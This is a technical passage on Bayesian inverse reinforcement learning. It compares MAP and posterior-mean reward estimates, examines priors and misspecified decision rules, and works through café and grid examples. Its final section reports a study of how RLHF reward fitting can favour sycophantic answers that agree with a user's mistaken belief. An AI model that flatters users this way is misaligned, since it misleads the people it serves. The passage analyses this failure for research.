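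The zero in the last row is exact. At d = 0 the slope of the log likelihood is 7 − 5 = 2, and the log of a Laplace prior with a scale of 0.5 or less falls at least that steeply as d moves away from zero. Even though the estimate is zero, the posterior with a scale of 0.5 still gives a 79 per cent probability that the diner prefers A, and its mean is 0.37.

MAP estimation is closely related to penalised fitting, which subtracts a penalty for large weights from a measure of fit. Up to a constant, the log posterior is the log likelihood plus the log prior. For a weight at distance d from the prior mean, a normal prior with variance v therefore amounts to a penalty of d²/(2v), as in ridge regression, and a Laplace prior with scale b amounts to a penalty of |d|/b, as in the lasso. *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise* (Suresh and Doshi, 2021) uses such an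 objective for a robot that learns to sort onions by watching a person who is sometimes hidden from its camera.

Qiao and Beling (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, consider an agent that never errs, so each observed action becomes a linear constraint on the rewards. Under a normal prior, the MAP estimate is the point closest to the prior's centre that meets all the constraints, and a computer can find it efficiently. But if the centre is zero, the estimate is zero everywhere, because zero rewards are consistent with any choice. For a strict maximiser who always goes to A, the only constraint on the gap d is d ≥ 0. With a prior variance of 1, the MAP estimate of d is 0 and the posterior mean is 0.80.

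The prior also sets the scale of values. With β = 1, gaps in value are relative to the diner's noise, so a larger prior standard deviation means the observer expects diners to choose more consistently. When two cafés differ in value by one standard deviation, the diner chooses the better one 62 per cent of the time if the prior variance is 0.25, 73 per cent if it is 1 and 88 per cent if it is 4.

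### When two features compete

The prior matters even more when the observer wants to know why the diner prefers A. In the earlier example, café A scored one unit higher than B for food and charged half a unit more. The gap is therefore the weight on food plus half the weight on price, and the ten lunches are evidence only about that sum.

With independent normal priors of variance 1 on the two weights, the MAP estimate is 0.50 for food and 0.25 for price. This implies that the diner enjoys paying, because A costs more and the normal prior spreads weight over both food and price. Laplace priors of scale 1 give a weight of 0.41 on food and exactly zero on price, since a unit of weight on food adds twice as much to the utility gap as a unit on price. An observer who knows that people dislike paying could centre the normal prior for price on −1, which changes the estimates to 0.79 for food and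 −0.60 for price.

### Ramachandran and Amir's priors

In sequential problems, Ramachandran and Amir give each state its own reward. They usually treat these rewards as independent and suggest several priors for different kinds of problem.

| Prior | What it assumes about rewards |
|---|---|
| Uniform | Every value between two limits is equally likely |
| Normal or Laplace, centred on zero | Most states matter very little |
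| Beta | Most states have low rewards, and a few goals have high ones |
| Ising | Similar states have related rewards |

Their Beta prior does not quite match its description. If x is the reward as a fraction of the maximum, the prior density is proportional to 1/√(x(1 − x)). This is symmetric, so a state has about a 20 per cent chance of a reward in the top tenth of the range and the same chance of one in the bottom tenth. A Beta prior that favoured low rewards would fit a world with few goals better. The density is also infinite at both ends of the range. Because the likelihood is positive there, the posterior density is infinite at both ends too, which makes a MAP estimate uninformative but does not affect the posterior mean in this way.

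The Ising prior comes from the physics of magnets. Ramachandran and Amir used it for adventure games in which an agent explores a dungeon, collecting treasure and avoiding guards and traps. A list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has a key and whether a door is locked, describes each state. Two states are neighbours if they differ in one fact. Many such differences hardly matter, since a locked door is irrelevant once the agent has the treasure. The prior is

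P(R) ∝ exp[−J Σ R(s)R(s′) − H Σ R(s)],

where the first sum runs over pairs of neighbours and the second over all states. J sets how strongly neighbours' rewards are linked, and H shifts rewards up or down overall. With the signs as written, J must be negative for neighbours to tend to have similar rewards.

Ramachandran and Amir generated games by filling dungeons with objects from a database of common-sense knowledge. The Ising prior gave estimates closer to the true rewards than the uniform and normal priors did. They chose the Ising prior to match the structure they expected in these games, so the test shows that accurate background knowledge helps, not that the Ising prior is a good default.

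### The case for the posterior mean

Ramachandran and Amir prefer to report the posterior mean, which minimises the expected squared error, while the posterior median minimises the expected absolute error. They also point out that posteriors in inverse reinforcement learning typically have several peaks. If a high reward in any of three states would explain the agent's behaviour, the MAP estimate includes only one of these explanations, even if it is just slightly more probable than the other two.

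Ramachandran and Amir state in their Theorem 2 that when the agent's policy is optimal and the observer knows all of it, Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm gives the same answer as MAP estimation with a Laplace prior. They omit the proof, but the connection is natural because the algorithm penalises the absolute size of the rewards.

Theorem 3 is about an observer who wants to act on the agent's behalf. For a given reward function, a plan's loss is how far its value falls short of the best plan's value. The theorem states that the plan with the lowest expected loss is the one optimal for the posterior mean reward.

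The proof uses the fact that the value of a fixed plan π from a starting state s is a weighted sum of the rewards, where the weights w(s, π) count discounted visits to each state. Averaging over the posterior gives

E[w(s, π)·R] = w(s, π)·E[R].

The right-hand side is the plan's value under the mean reward, so the best plan for the mean reward also has the highest expected value. The value of the best plan for each R does not depend on π, so maximising expected value also minimises expected loss. The observer can therefore average the rewards first and plan once.

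Ramachandran and Amir claim this for every norm (a standard way of combining the losses from different starting states into one number), but their argument proves it only when the losses are added. Suppose an assistant books weekday and weekend lunches for a diner who is equally likely to be one of two types. One type prefers A by 1 on weekdays and 0.9 at weekends. The other prefers B by 0.9 on weekdays and 1 at weekends. The mean reward slightly favours A on weekdays and B at weekends. Following it loses a total of 0.9 for either type, while always booking A loses 0 or 1.9, an average of 0.95. But if only the larger of the two losses counts, following the mean reward still loses 0.9 for either type, while always booking A loses 0 or 1, an average of 0.5.

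Minimizing total loss is a reasonable goal for most purposes, so the theorem remains a good argument for reporting the mean, though it assumes that the prior and the decision rule are right.

### A chain of five states

Choi and Kim (2011) argue for MAP in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They object that the posterior mean averages over all reward functions, including infinitely many that conflict with the agent's behaviour, so a plan based on the mean may also conflict with that behaviour.

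In their example, five states form a row from s₁ to s₅. The first action moves the agent right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4. The second always takes it to s₁. The true reward is 0.1 at s₁, 1 at s₅ and 0 in between, and with a discount factor of 0.9 the best plan is to choose the first action in every state. The observer sees the agent take the best action in each state, knows the three middle rewards, and must infer the other two. Both lie between 0 and 1 and have normal priors centred on the true values, with variance 1.

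The best plan for the MAP reward matches the true best plan. The best plan for the posterior mean reward stays at s₁ once it gets there. With a uniform prior, the posterior mean does worse, and its plan also returns to s₁ from s₂.

To see why, assume that an agent that tries to move off either end stays where it is. Heading right from s₁ is then worthwhile only if the reward at s₅ is at least 3.9 times the reward at s₁. The true ratio is 10, but if both rewards are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the ratio is at least 3.9 only 13 per cent of the time. The prior therefore strongly favours rewards that conflict with what the agent did, and a few observed actions do not fully outweigh it.

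The example also favours MAP more than it seems to. Cutting off the normal curves at 0 and 1 moves the prior means to 0.47 for s₁ and 0.54 for s₅, although Choi and Kim describe them as equal to the true rewards. Only the peak of the prior stays at the true rewards, so the MAP estimate starts from the right answer and the posterior mean does not.

The posterior mean can conflict with the agent's policy only because the softmax rule allows for mistakes. The reward functions that make a given policy optimal satisfy a set of linear inequalities, and any average of those functions satisfies them too. So if an observer knew the whole policy and was certain that the agent never errs, the policy would always be optimal under the observer's mean reward. But an observer who thinks the agent may have made a mistake at s₁ has a reason to consider a different action there.

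### Earlier methods as MAP estimates

Choi and Kim also show that several earlier methods amount to MAP estimation. They replace the softmax likelihood with the more general exp(βf), where f measures how well a reward function R fits the observed behaviour. Each method then corresponds to a choice of f and a prior.

| Earlier method | Measure of fit f | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell's method for sampled behaviour | Agent's value minus the best possible value under R | Uniform |
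| Maximum margin planning, without its loss function | The same difference, or its square as a penalty | Normal |
| Syed and Schapire's game-theoretic method | Smallest advantage over the agent on any feature, under the best plan for R | Uniform |
| Policy matching | Minus the squared difference between predicted and observed action frequencies | Uniform |
| Maximum entropy IRL | Log probability of the observed paths | Uniform |

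The comparison makes hidden assumptions explicit. With the measure in the first row, a reward of zero everywhere fits perfectly, since every plan is then equally good, and a uniform prior gives the observer no reason to reject it. The comparison doesn't imply that the methods' inventors believed in the corresponding priors. Almost any method that balances fit against a penalty can be written this way, and for most of the measures in the table, exp(βf) is not a model of how an agent chooses.

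To find the MAP estimate, Choi and Kim start from a reward function and repeatedly move it in the direction that increases the posterior fastest. They prove that this direction exists almost everywhere. Each plan's value is a weighted sum of the rewards, and the best achievable value is the largest of these sums, so its graph consists of flat pieces joined at edges where the best plan changes. Their algorithm checks whether a new reward function has the same best plan as an earlier one and, if so, reuses the earlier calculations. This made it 1.5 to 4.2 times as fast.

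The method converged much faster than the sampling needed for the posterior mean. However, it finds only a nearby peak of the posterior, so when there are several peaks, the result may not be the most probable reward function.

### Wrong weights, good plans

Choi and Kim compared the two estimates on square grids divided into regions, with a weight for each region. The true weights came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 0.1. The observer saw ten paths of 50 steps and used either a uniform prior or this normal distribution as the prior. These are the results for a 24 × 24 grid with 36 weights, averaged over ten sets of paths.

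| Estimate | Prior | Error in the weights | Loss from the resulting plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | Uniform | 3.27 | 1.38 |
| MAP | Uniform | 4.45 | 0.13 |
| Posterior mean | True | 0.86 | 2.21 |
| MAP | True | 0.83 | 0.16 |

With MAP, the true prior reduced the error in the weights by about four-fifths but made almost no difference to the plan. To plan well, the observer only needs to identify where to go, and many sets of weights lead to the same destination. The error of 4.45 is much larger than the error of about 1.9 from guessing zero for every weight. A good prior therefore matters far more to an observer who wants to describe what the agent values than to one who only wants to copy its success on the same grid.

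Choi and Kim write that MAP was consistently better than the mean on both measures. With the true prior, this holds in all four settings where they ran both methods, although three of the four differences in loss were small. With the uniform prior, MAP had the larger error in the weights in all four settings, but produced the better plan in three. In the fourth, a 32 × 32 grid with 64 weights, its loss was 1.63, compared with 0.35 for the mean.

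They also tested a simulated car race in which the driver wanted to reach the goal and mildly enjoyed high speed. The true weight on high speed was 0.1, but the posterior mean was 0.32 and the MAP estimate was 0.29. The small difference between the two estimates had a large effect on the plans. The driver took about 20 steps to reach the goal, the plan from the MAP estimate took 25, and the plan from the mean took 33 because it kept the car at high speed on the track for longer.

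*Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019) later reported another mixed result, comparing agents trained on the MAP reward with agents trained on the mean in five Atari games. The rewards were inferred from rankings of recorded play. The MAP agent scored higher in four games, though in one of them by only 1,440 to 1,438. In the fifth, *Seaquest*, the agent trained on the mean scored 967 and the MAP agent 571. Theorem 3 does not predict these scores, because it assumes that the agent finds the best plan for its reward, which training on a video game rarely achieves.

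### The most probable answer depends on the scale

The MAP estimate also depends on how the observer expresses the diner's preference for A. The observer can use the value gap d, the chance p of choosing A, or the ratio of the two cafés' strengths in Luce's notation, e^d. Each of these numbers determines the others, but converting the most probable value of one generally doesn't give the most probable value of another.

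The peak can move when the observer changes scale because a probability density measures probability per unit, and the new scale may stretch some intervals more than others. Where it stretches an interval, the same probability covers more units and the density falls. Moving from the gap d to the ratio e^d, for example, divides the density by e^d, which lowers it most at large gaps and moves the peak towards smaller ones.

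With the usual normal prior on d and seven visits to A out of ten, the results are as follows.

| Scale on which the observer finds the peak | Value gap this implies | Chance of A next time |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of A's strength to B's | 0.29 | 57% |
| Value gap | 0.58 | 64% |
| Chance of choosing A | 0.68 | 66% |
| Ratio of B's strength to A's | 0.90 | 71% |

The posterior is the same in every row, yet the gap implied by the estimate triples when the observer divides B's strength by A's instead of A's by B's. A change of units, such as from pounds to pence, would cause no such shift, because it stretches every interval equally.

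The posterior mean also changes under these conversions, since the average of a ratio is not the ratio at the average gap. But Theorem 3 shows that reward is the scale to use for choosing a plan, because a plan's value is a sum of rewards, not of their logarithms or ratios. For a single quantity, the posterior median corresponds to the same preference on every scale. Here it is a gap of about 0.6.

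### What a single estimate hides

A single estimate doesn't include a measure of its own uncertainty. An assistant given only the gap of 0.58 would book A every day and expect to lose nothing, although there is a 14 per cent chance that the diner prefers B. The ten lunches don't justify much confidence, but much stronger evidence could have produced the same estimate.

*Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a hospital robot that learns to lift patients out of bed by watching people do it. Before using it on patients, its operators would want to know how bad its plan might be. The paper's method first fixes the total size of the reward weights, because otherwise doubling every weight would double the loss. It then draws many reward functions from the posterior, calculates the plan's loss under each, and reports a level that the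 loss exceeds in only, say, 5 per cent of cases. If the level is too high, the robot can ask for more demonstrations. For the assistant that books A every day, the 5 per cent level is a loss of about 0.3 per lunch.

The Atari experiment shows how much information an average can leave out. In *Breakout*, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. The researchers tested a policy that never releases the ball, and so never scores. They ran it for almost 100,000 steps and compared its total reward under the posterior with that of the trained agents.

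| Policy | Average total reward under the posterior | Total reward at the lowest 5 per cent | Average true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the mean reward | 88 | 25 | 393 |
| Trained on the MAP reward | 2,030 | 76 | 420 |
| Never releases the ball | 6,256 | −135 | 0 |

Most of the sampled reward functions probably gave a little reward at every step, so a game that never ended scored very highly. The flaw is visible in the lowest 5 per cent but not in the average. This is a problem for Theorem 3's advice as well as for MAP. Judged by total reward over the game, the useless policy does far better under the mean reward than the agent trained on that reward. That agent played well only because training did not find this way to collect reward.

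Considering the worst cases doesn't always change the plan. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a test on 100 random grids, with scores scaled so that 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the best possible. With accurate samples from the posterior, a plan for the mean reward scored 75 on the true reward, and a plan that maximised the average of the worst tenth of outcomes scored 76. Under the posterior, the two plans averaged 60 and 62 over the worst tenth of outcomes, a difference well within the uncertainty.

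The computation needed for a posterior used to be a strong practical reason to settle for one estimate. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) reports that learning from rankings let a laptop draw 100,000 reward functions for an Atari game in about five minutes, whereas standard Bayesian IRL needed more than ten hours for one. Wei and colleagues, who report a MAP estimate, note that they could approximate the full posterior with little change to their approach.

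### Averaging over every compatible reward

Even unlimited data leaves many reward functions that explain the agent's behaviour equally well. These can lead to different plans once the surroundings change, so the observer still has to choose among them. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) compares three ways to do this. The observer can pick one compatible reward, as MAP does, but it may be wrong. The observer can also plan for the worst compatible reward, which may lead to an overly cautious plan, or minimise the average loss over all of them. Lazzati and Metelli favour minimising the average loss. By the same argument as in Theorem 3, this only requires finding the mean of the compatible rewards, which they call the centroid.

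Averaging over rewards requires weighting them, and a uniform prior over rewards is not neutral about behaviour. In Choi and Kim's chain, for example, if the rewards at s₁ and s₅ are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, returning to s₁ from every state is the best plan with probability 70 per cent, and heading right from every state is best with probability 13 per cent. An observer who chose this prior to avoid making assumptions has therefore assumed that the agent will probably go back to s₁.

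Lazzati and Metelli therefore spread the prior evenly over a different set of rewards. They limit the value of the best plan and the value lost by departing from it, instead of limiting the rewards themselves. Every deterministic policy then has the same prior probability of being optimal. They treat this prior as a mathematical tool and do not claim that real agents' rewards follow it.

The centroid turns out to have a simple formula. For an agent that never errs, it gives a reward of 1 to the agent's action in each state it visited and 0 to the other actions there. For an agent that applies softmax to Q-values, it is

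r(s, a) = ln[π(a | s) / max π(a′ | s)],

where π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and the maximum is over the actions available in that state. The agent's most frequent action gets a reward of 0, and rarer actions get negative rewards. A diner who goes to A exactly 70 per cent of the time would get 0 for A and −0.85 for B, which reproduces the maximum-likelihood gap.

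In the original environment, planning with the centroid produces an optimal plan for the true reward if the decision rule is right. In a new environment, it tends to repeat the agent's actions. Lazzati and Metelli tested it on a grid where each arrow moved the agent in the opposite direction from before, and the resulting plans were mostly attempts to replay the original actions. They also cite earlier work that found errors when people applied a closely related reward, ln π(a | s), to new environments.

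In the loyalty card example, the price-conscious diner with no stamp goes to B slightly more often than to A, because a paid lunch at B earns a free one. The centroid puts A's reward 0.21 below B's in that state. If café B ended the scheme, a plan based on the centroid would still send the diner there, although the diner prefers an ordinary lunch at A by 0.5. The centroid averages over all compatible rewards, including many in which the diner simply likes going to B. To predict that the diner would switch to A, the observer needs a prior under which the diner cares only about a café's food and prices.

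## How wrong the inference goes when the assumed rule is wrong

A diner has three cafés nearby, A, B and C, worth 10, 9 and 0. Each day the diner has an 80 per cent chance of going to the best café, and otherwise picks one of the three at random. The diner therefore goes to A on 86.7 per cent of days, and to B and C on 6.7 per cent each.

The odds are 13 to 1 for A over B and for A over C, so with enough data an observer who assumes softmax choice with β = 1 infers a gap of ln 13, or about 2.6, in both cases. The real gaps are 1 and 10. The observer correctly identifies A as the best café, but the inferred gaps don't measure the real ones, because this diner would produce the same record whatever B and C were worth, as long as A was better. The observer also can't tell from the record that the diner prefers B to C. If A closed, the diner would go to B on 90 per cent of days, but the observer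 would expect an even split.

A different kind of record would preserve the order. Suppose only two of the cafés open on any one day, each pair equally often, and the diner goes to the better of the two 90 per cent of the time. Softmax can't match all three pairs, because odds of 9 to 1 for A over B and for B over C would imply 81 to 1 for A over C. The best fit gets the order right but wrongly spaces the cafés equally, with A about 1.63 above B and B the same distance above C.

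### What the estimate converges to

Let p be the agent's actual choice probabilities and q the probabilities that the assumed rule gives for some candidate values. As the record grows, the average log likelihood per choice approaches Σ p ln q, which we can split into two parts:

Σ p ln q = Σ p ln p − KL(p ‖ q), where KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p ln(p/q).

Only the second part depends on the candidate values, so the maximum-likelihood estimate converges to the values that minimise the KL divergence, a measure of how far the assumed rule's predictions are from the agent's behaviour. The MAP estimate converges to the same values unless the prior excludes them, because the log prior stays fixed while each choice adds a term to the log likelihood.

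When all three cafés are open, the smallest divergence is zero because softmax can reproduce the diner's frequencies exactly, so no test of fit on this record could show that the rule is wrong. With pairs of cafés, the divergence stays above zero, and an observer with enough data could notice the poor fit.

More data make the observer surer of the wrong answer. After 1,500 lunches in the usual proportions, the standard error of the gap between A and B is about 0.1, so the real gap of 1 is about 15 standard errors from the estimate. Chan and colleagues found that assuming a wrong rule can be worse than ignoring the choices, which is an example of this misplaced confidence.

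### Which errors softmax tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors in the decision rule matter when data are unlimited. The agent has a true reward function R* and follows a rule g, which turns R* into a policy. The observer sees this policy and assumes a rule f, so they look for a reward function R_h that satisfies

f(R_h) = g(R*).

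The assumed rule f is robust to the true rule g if R_h is equivalent to R* for every R*. Skalse and Abate's weaker standard of equivalence requires the two reward functions to have the same best policies, and their stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order. The definition also requires that inference with f recovers an equivalent reward function when f is the true rule, and that the agent never does anything that is impossible under f.

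By the weaker standard, softmax is robust to every rule under which the agent takes each action sometimes and the best action most often. The observer ranks the actions in each state by frequency, and the best policy depends only on the top-ranked action. The careless diner meets this condition, as would a diner who went to the best café 40 per cent of the time and to each of the others 30 per cent, regardless of the gaps in value between them.

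Strict maximisation allows for no errors in choice, so an observer who assumes it would again wrongly conclude from the careless diner's mixed record that the diner values all three cafés equally.

Under the stricter standard, softmax is robust only to a wrong β, including one that varies with the reward function. A wrong β multiplies the inferred rewards by a positive constant, which can't change the order of any two plans. Other errors can change that order. For the careless diner, always going to B is worth 9 per lunch and alternating between A and C is worth 5, but the inferred values put the alternating plan ahead by 1.3. An assistant that can't book A every day would need to compare these two plans correctly.

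Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β could do serious harm. This seems to conflict with Skalse and Abate's result, but that result assumes an observer who has unlimited data and can choose any scale for the reward function. Ghosal and colleagues' observer had only a few responses, so a single mistake could carry too much weight. It also considered only reward functions of one size, so it could not compensate for the wrong β by rescaling.

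An observer can infer the wrong preference just by confusing two versions of softmax. In the earlier example, one route to town takes the north road and two take the south road. If the northern route is better than either southern one by 0.3, a driver who applies softmax to whole paths still takes the south road 60 per cent of the time, because two of the three routes start there. An observer who assumes softmax over single actions, with perfect choices afterwards, would infer that the south road is better by 0.39.

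### Discount factors and dynamics

Neither standard tolerates a wrong discount factor or a wrong model of what actions lead to, except in trivial environments. Skalse and Abate prove this for almost any sensible decision rule. In a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they explain that the problem comes from changes to the reward that matter under one discount factor but not under another.

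Suppose a diner chooses between A, worth 0, and B, which brings a reward of r₁ today and r₂ tomorrow. The diner's discount factor is 0.89, but the observer assumes 0.9. The diner picks B 73 per cent of the time, so with β = 1 the observer concludes that

r₁ + 0.9r₂ = 1.

Rewards of 1 today and 0 tomorrow satisfy this equation, and so do rewards of −179 today and 200 tomorrow. At a discount factor of 0.9, the diner's choices could not distinguish the two pairs. But at the diner's actual discount factor of 0.89, the first pair makes B better than A by 1, and the second makes B worse than A by 1. An assistant that adopted the second pair and planned with the diner's actual discount factor would book the wrong café.

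The example works only if the rewards are very large compared with the preference they produce. If the observer knew that every reward was between −10 and 10, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor could change B's value by at most 0.1. Skalse and Abate accept that narrowing the range of reward functions may avoid some of their negative results, but the narrower range must still contain the true reward function. The discount factor is also hard to know, since estimates of how fast people discount the future vary widely between studies.

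A wrong model of the environment has a similar effect. On a slippery grid, an agent that tries to go right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. One reward function gives 3 for a move straight right. Another gives −1 for that move and 2 for each diagonal move to the right. Both give the opposite amounts for the corresponding moves to the left. Under either function, trying to go right gives an average reward of 1, trying to go left gives −1, and trying to go up or down gives 0. Agents with these two reward functions therefore behave identically on the slippery grid.

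An observer who thinks the grid is firm will therefore infer the same reward function for both agents. But on firm ground, one agent gains by going right and the other by going left, so the inferred reward function must be badly wrong for at least one of them.

### Small differences in behaviour, large errors in reward

Under Skalse and Abate's earlier standards, two reward functions are either equivalent or not. In 2024 they measured how far apart two functions are. Their measure first removes everything that doesn't affect the ranking of policies, which for the three cafés means subtracting the average value. It then scales each result to length 1 and takes half the distance between them. A distance of 0 means the two functions rank all policies identically, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. A small distance guarantees that an agent optimising one function will not do badly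 when judged by the other.

Skalse and Abate say that unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart, although by their formula two perpendicular ones are 0.71 apart. The careless diner's real and inferred values are 0.46 apart, even though the same café is best under both.

By this measure, if the assumed discount factor differs at all from the true one, the error is not guaranteed to be below 0.5. The same is true of the environment's dynamics. Both theorems apply to strict maximisation, softmax over actions and softmax over paths.

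A further theorem shows that if the assumed rule is continuous, meaning that a small change in the reward causes only a small change in behaviour, then an arbitrarily small difference in the observed policy can produce an error arbitrarily close to the maximum. Softmax is continuous. A diner who values A above B by 0.01 goes to A 50.25 per cent of the time, and one with the opposite preference goes there 49.75 per cent of the time. A departure from softmax of half a percentage point could therefore reverse the inferred ranking. Ruling out small rewards would not help, because values of 5.01 and 5 lead to the same behaviour as 0.01 and 0.

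This is consistent with the 2023 finding that softmax tolerates many errors, because the tolerance depends on the kind of error, and the size of an error is a poor guide to its effect. Skalse and Abate show that an error in the rule is harmless exactly when the agent behaves like a softmax agent whose reward function is close to the real one. Changing β from 1 to 10 can transform an agent's behaviour without affecting the inferred ranking, while a shift of half a percentage point in choice probabilities can reverse the ranking if the agent is nearly indifferent. The 2023 result also guarantees only the right best policy, and only if the best action remains the most frequent one.

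The 2024 results describe the worst case, in which one unfavourable pair of reward functions is enough to rule out a guarantee. Some of those pairs matter little in practice. The measure ignores scale, so reversing a preference of 0.01 counts as the largest possible error, but an assistant that always booked the wrong café would leave this diner only 0.01 worse off per lunch. The discount example is more worrying because the reversed preference there was as large as 1.

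### When the error stays in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022). They measure error in the assumed decision rule by KL divergence, and error in the inferred reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters.

In the worst case, a small error in the assumed rule can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any record of choices along a continuous scale, and any assumed rule, it is possible to construct an agent whose behaviour is as close to that rule as we like, but whose inferred reward has a squared error more than half the largest possible. The agent is also more likely to choose the recorded actions than any others, so the error does not depend on the observer seeing unlikely choices.

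One of their examples amounts to a person setting a dial between 0 and 1. A single parameter, also between 0 and 1, determines whether the person prefers low or high settings. The observer sees one choice very close to 1 and infers a strong preference for high settings. In fact the person prefers low ones but is oddly drawn to a tiny interval around the observed setting, where the probability density is a billion times what it would otherwise be. If the interval is a trillionth of the scale wide, the person chooses a setting inside it only about once in 1,700 tries. The person's overall behaviour therefore matches the observer's assumed rule almost exactly.

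Hong and colleagues call this construction adversarial and think it unlikely in practice. The bias has to fall exactly on the recorded actions. Each of those actions is individually the most probable, but a record of only such actions is not typical of the agent.

Their positive result needs a condition called strong log-concavity. For every action, the logarithm of its probability must curve downwards as the reward parameters change, by at least some fixed amount c. With θ* for the true parameters and θ̃ for the estimate, they then show that

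average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence,

where the divergence compares the agent's behaviour with what the assumed rule predicts at the true reward, averaged over the states the agent visits.

With unlimited data, the estimate θ̃ has the highest average log likelihood of any candidate, and the curvature means that the value at θ* must be at least (c/2)‖θ̃ − θ*‖² lower. No candidate can have a higher average log likelihood than the agent's own probabilities, and θ* falls below those by exactly the KL divergence. The squared distance between θ̃ and θ* therefore can't exceed 2/c times the divergence, so cutting the divergence to a quarter halves the limit on the distance.

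How useful this guarantee is depends on c. For a softmax choice between two cafés, the curvature is β²σ(βd)[1 − σ(βd)], which is close to zero when the gap d is large. Suppose a diner chooses by softmax with β = 1 but picks at random on 10 per cent of days, and the observer doesn't know about the random days. The last column of the table gives the bound for an observer who considers only gaps no larger than the real one, in either direction.

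| Real gap | Inferred gap | Error | Largest error the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 2.28 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 2.82 | 2.18 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 2.94 | 7.06 | 115 |

The diner goes to the worse café 5 per cent of the time because of the random days alone, so the inferred gap can't exceed ln 19, or 2.94. These occasional random choices barely affect the estimate of a mild preference, but they make the estimate of a strong one far too low.

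Log-concavity also fails in some simple problems. Roughly, it requires that once an action becomes less attractive as a reward grows, it never becomes more attractive again. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid where going up is best if the unknown reward is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between.

Hong and colleagues' bounds for wrong discount factors and dynamics shrink steadily as the mistake shrinks, whereas Skalse and Abate find no such guarantee. The results differ because the papers consider different reward functions. Hong and colleagues assume that rewards have a known limit and that only one set of parameters best fits the agent's behaviour. Skalse and Abate allow reward to be shifted between today and tomorrow in ways that don't affect behaviour. The likelihood is flat along such a shift, so c is zero and Hong and colleagues' bound doesn't limit the error.

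Even where the bound applies, it can be loose. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, it limits the KL divergence to 3.6. By comparison, mistaking a 73 per cent chance for an even one gives a divergence of 0.11.

Skalse and Abate also object to measuring the error by squared distance. Doubling every reward can produce a large distance without changing how plans are ranked, while a very small reward function and its negative are close together but rank all plans in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues chose the distance between parameters because they could not know where someone would use the inferred reward, and even a slight error can lead to poor plans in an unfavourable environment.

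### Tests with simulated and human players

Hong and colleagues tested the relationship in three small grids. An agent could head for a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer point worth 1, and 30 per cent of the time it moved in a direction it had not intended. An observer had to infer the goal's value. Some agents underestimated the chance of slipping and others were short-sighted, but the observer assumed they had neither bias. Small differences in behaviour led to small errors in the inferred value.

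They found the same in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The observer tries to infer where the pad is. Some simulated players misjudged the power of their thrusters, and others had not finished learning the game.

Ten people played the game for the human test. They tended not to allow properly for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the combined recordings and treated it as the true human policy. They then gave the observer a series of assumed rules, each a mixture of this policy and a near-optimal player. As the human share of the mixture rose, the error in the observer's estimate of the pad's position fell. Small errors in the assumed rule never led to very large errors in the inferred reward.

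This result is encouraging, but the test was easy. The observer had to infer only one number, and mixing in the true policy always brings the assumed rule closer to the truth. By contrast, a researcher who adds a bias to a model by hand may correct one mistake and introduce another.

### Options the agent never considered

An observer can assume the right decision rule and still be wrong about which options the agent had. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) study this mistake in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, using Jeon and colleagues' framework. According to Skalse and Abate, Freedman and colleagues show that the mistake can be catastrophic.

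Suppose a new café charges the same as A and serves food that scores one unit higher. The diner hasn't heard of it and eats at A on ten days in a row. An observer who thinks the diner knew about both cafés counts the lunches as ten refusals of better food at the same price. With β = 1 and a normal prior of variance 1 on the weight for food, the MAP estimate of that weight is −1.63, and the observer is 99.8 per cent sure that the diner dislikes good food. The lunches are actually no evidence of what the diner likes, just as when café B was closed.

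Leaving out an option is less dangerous if the agent never chose it and softmax is otherwise correct. The odds among the remaining options don't depend on the missing one, so the omission doesn't lead the observer to misjudge them. The observer only loses what it could have learned from the agent passing over the missing option. An observer who is unsure whether the diner knew about the new café can therefore leave it out, but will learn less.

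### Four answers that no single scale can fit

When developers fit a softmax model to comparisons between a language model's answers, they usually call it a Bradley–Terry model. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) construct an example in which the fitted rewards contradict the preferences behind them. Two answers, a and b, agree with a user's mistaken belief, and two others, c and d, correct it. The language model gives a, b, c and d 10, 50, 30 and 10 per cent of the time, respectively, and the comparisons sample them in the same proportions.

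| Comparison | People who prefer the first answer | Prediction of the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| a or b | 49.1% | 42.6% |
| a or c | 41.4% | 39.7% |
| a or d | 12.6% | 50.2% |
| b or c | 35.6% | 47.0% |
| b or d | 98.0% | 57.6% |
| c or d | 5.6% | 60.5% |

People prefer d to c 94 per cent of the time, yet the fitted model gives c the higher reward. The preferences form a cycle: b usually beats d, d usually beats c, and c usually beats b. No set of rewards can reproduce a cycle, so the model is fitted to match each answer's total number of wins instead. Most of those totals depend on comparisons with b, the most common answer, and c does fairly well against b while d almost always loses to it.

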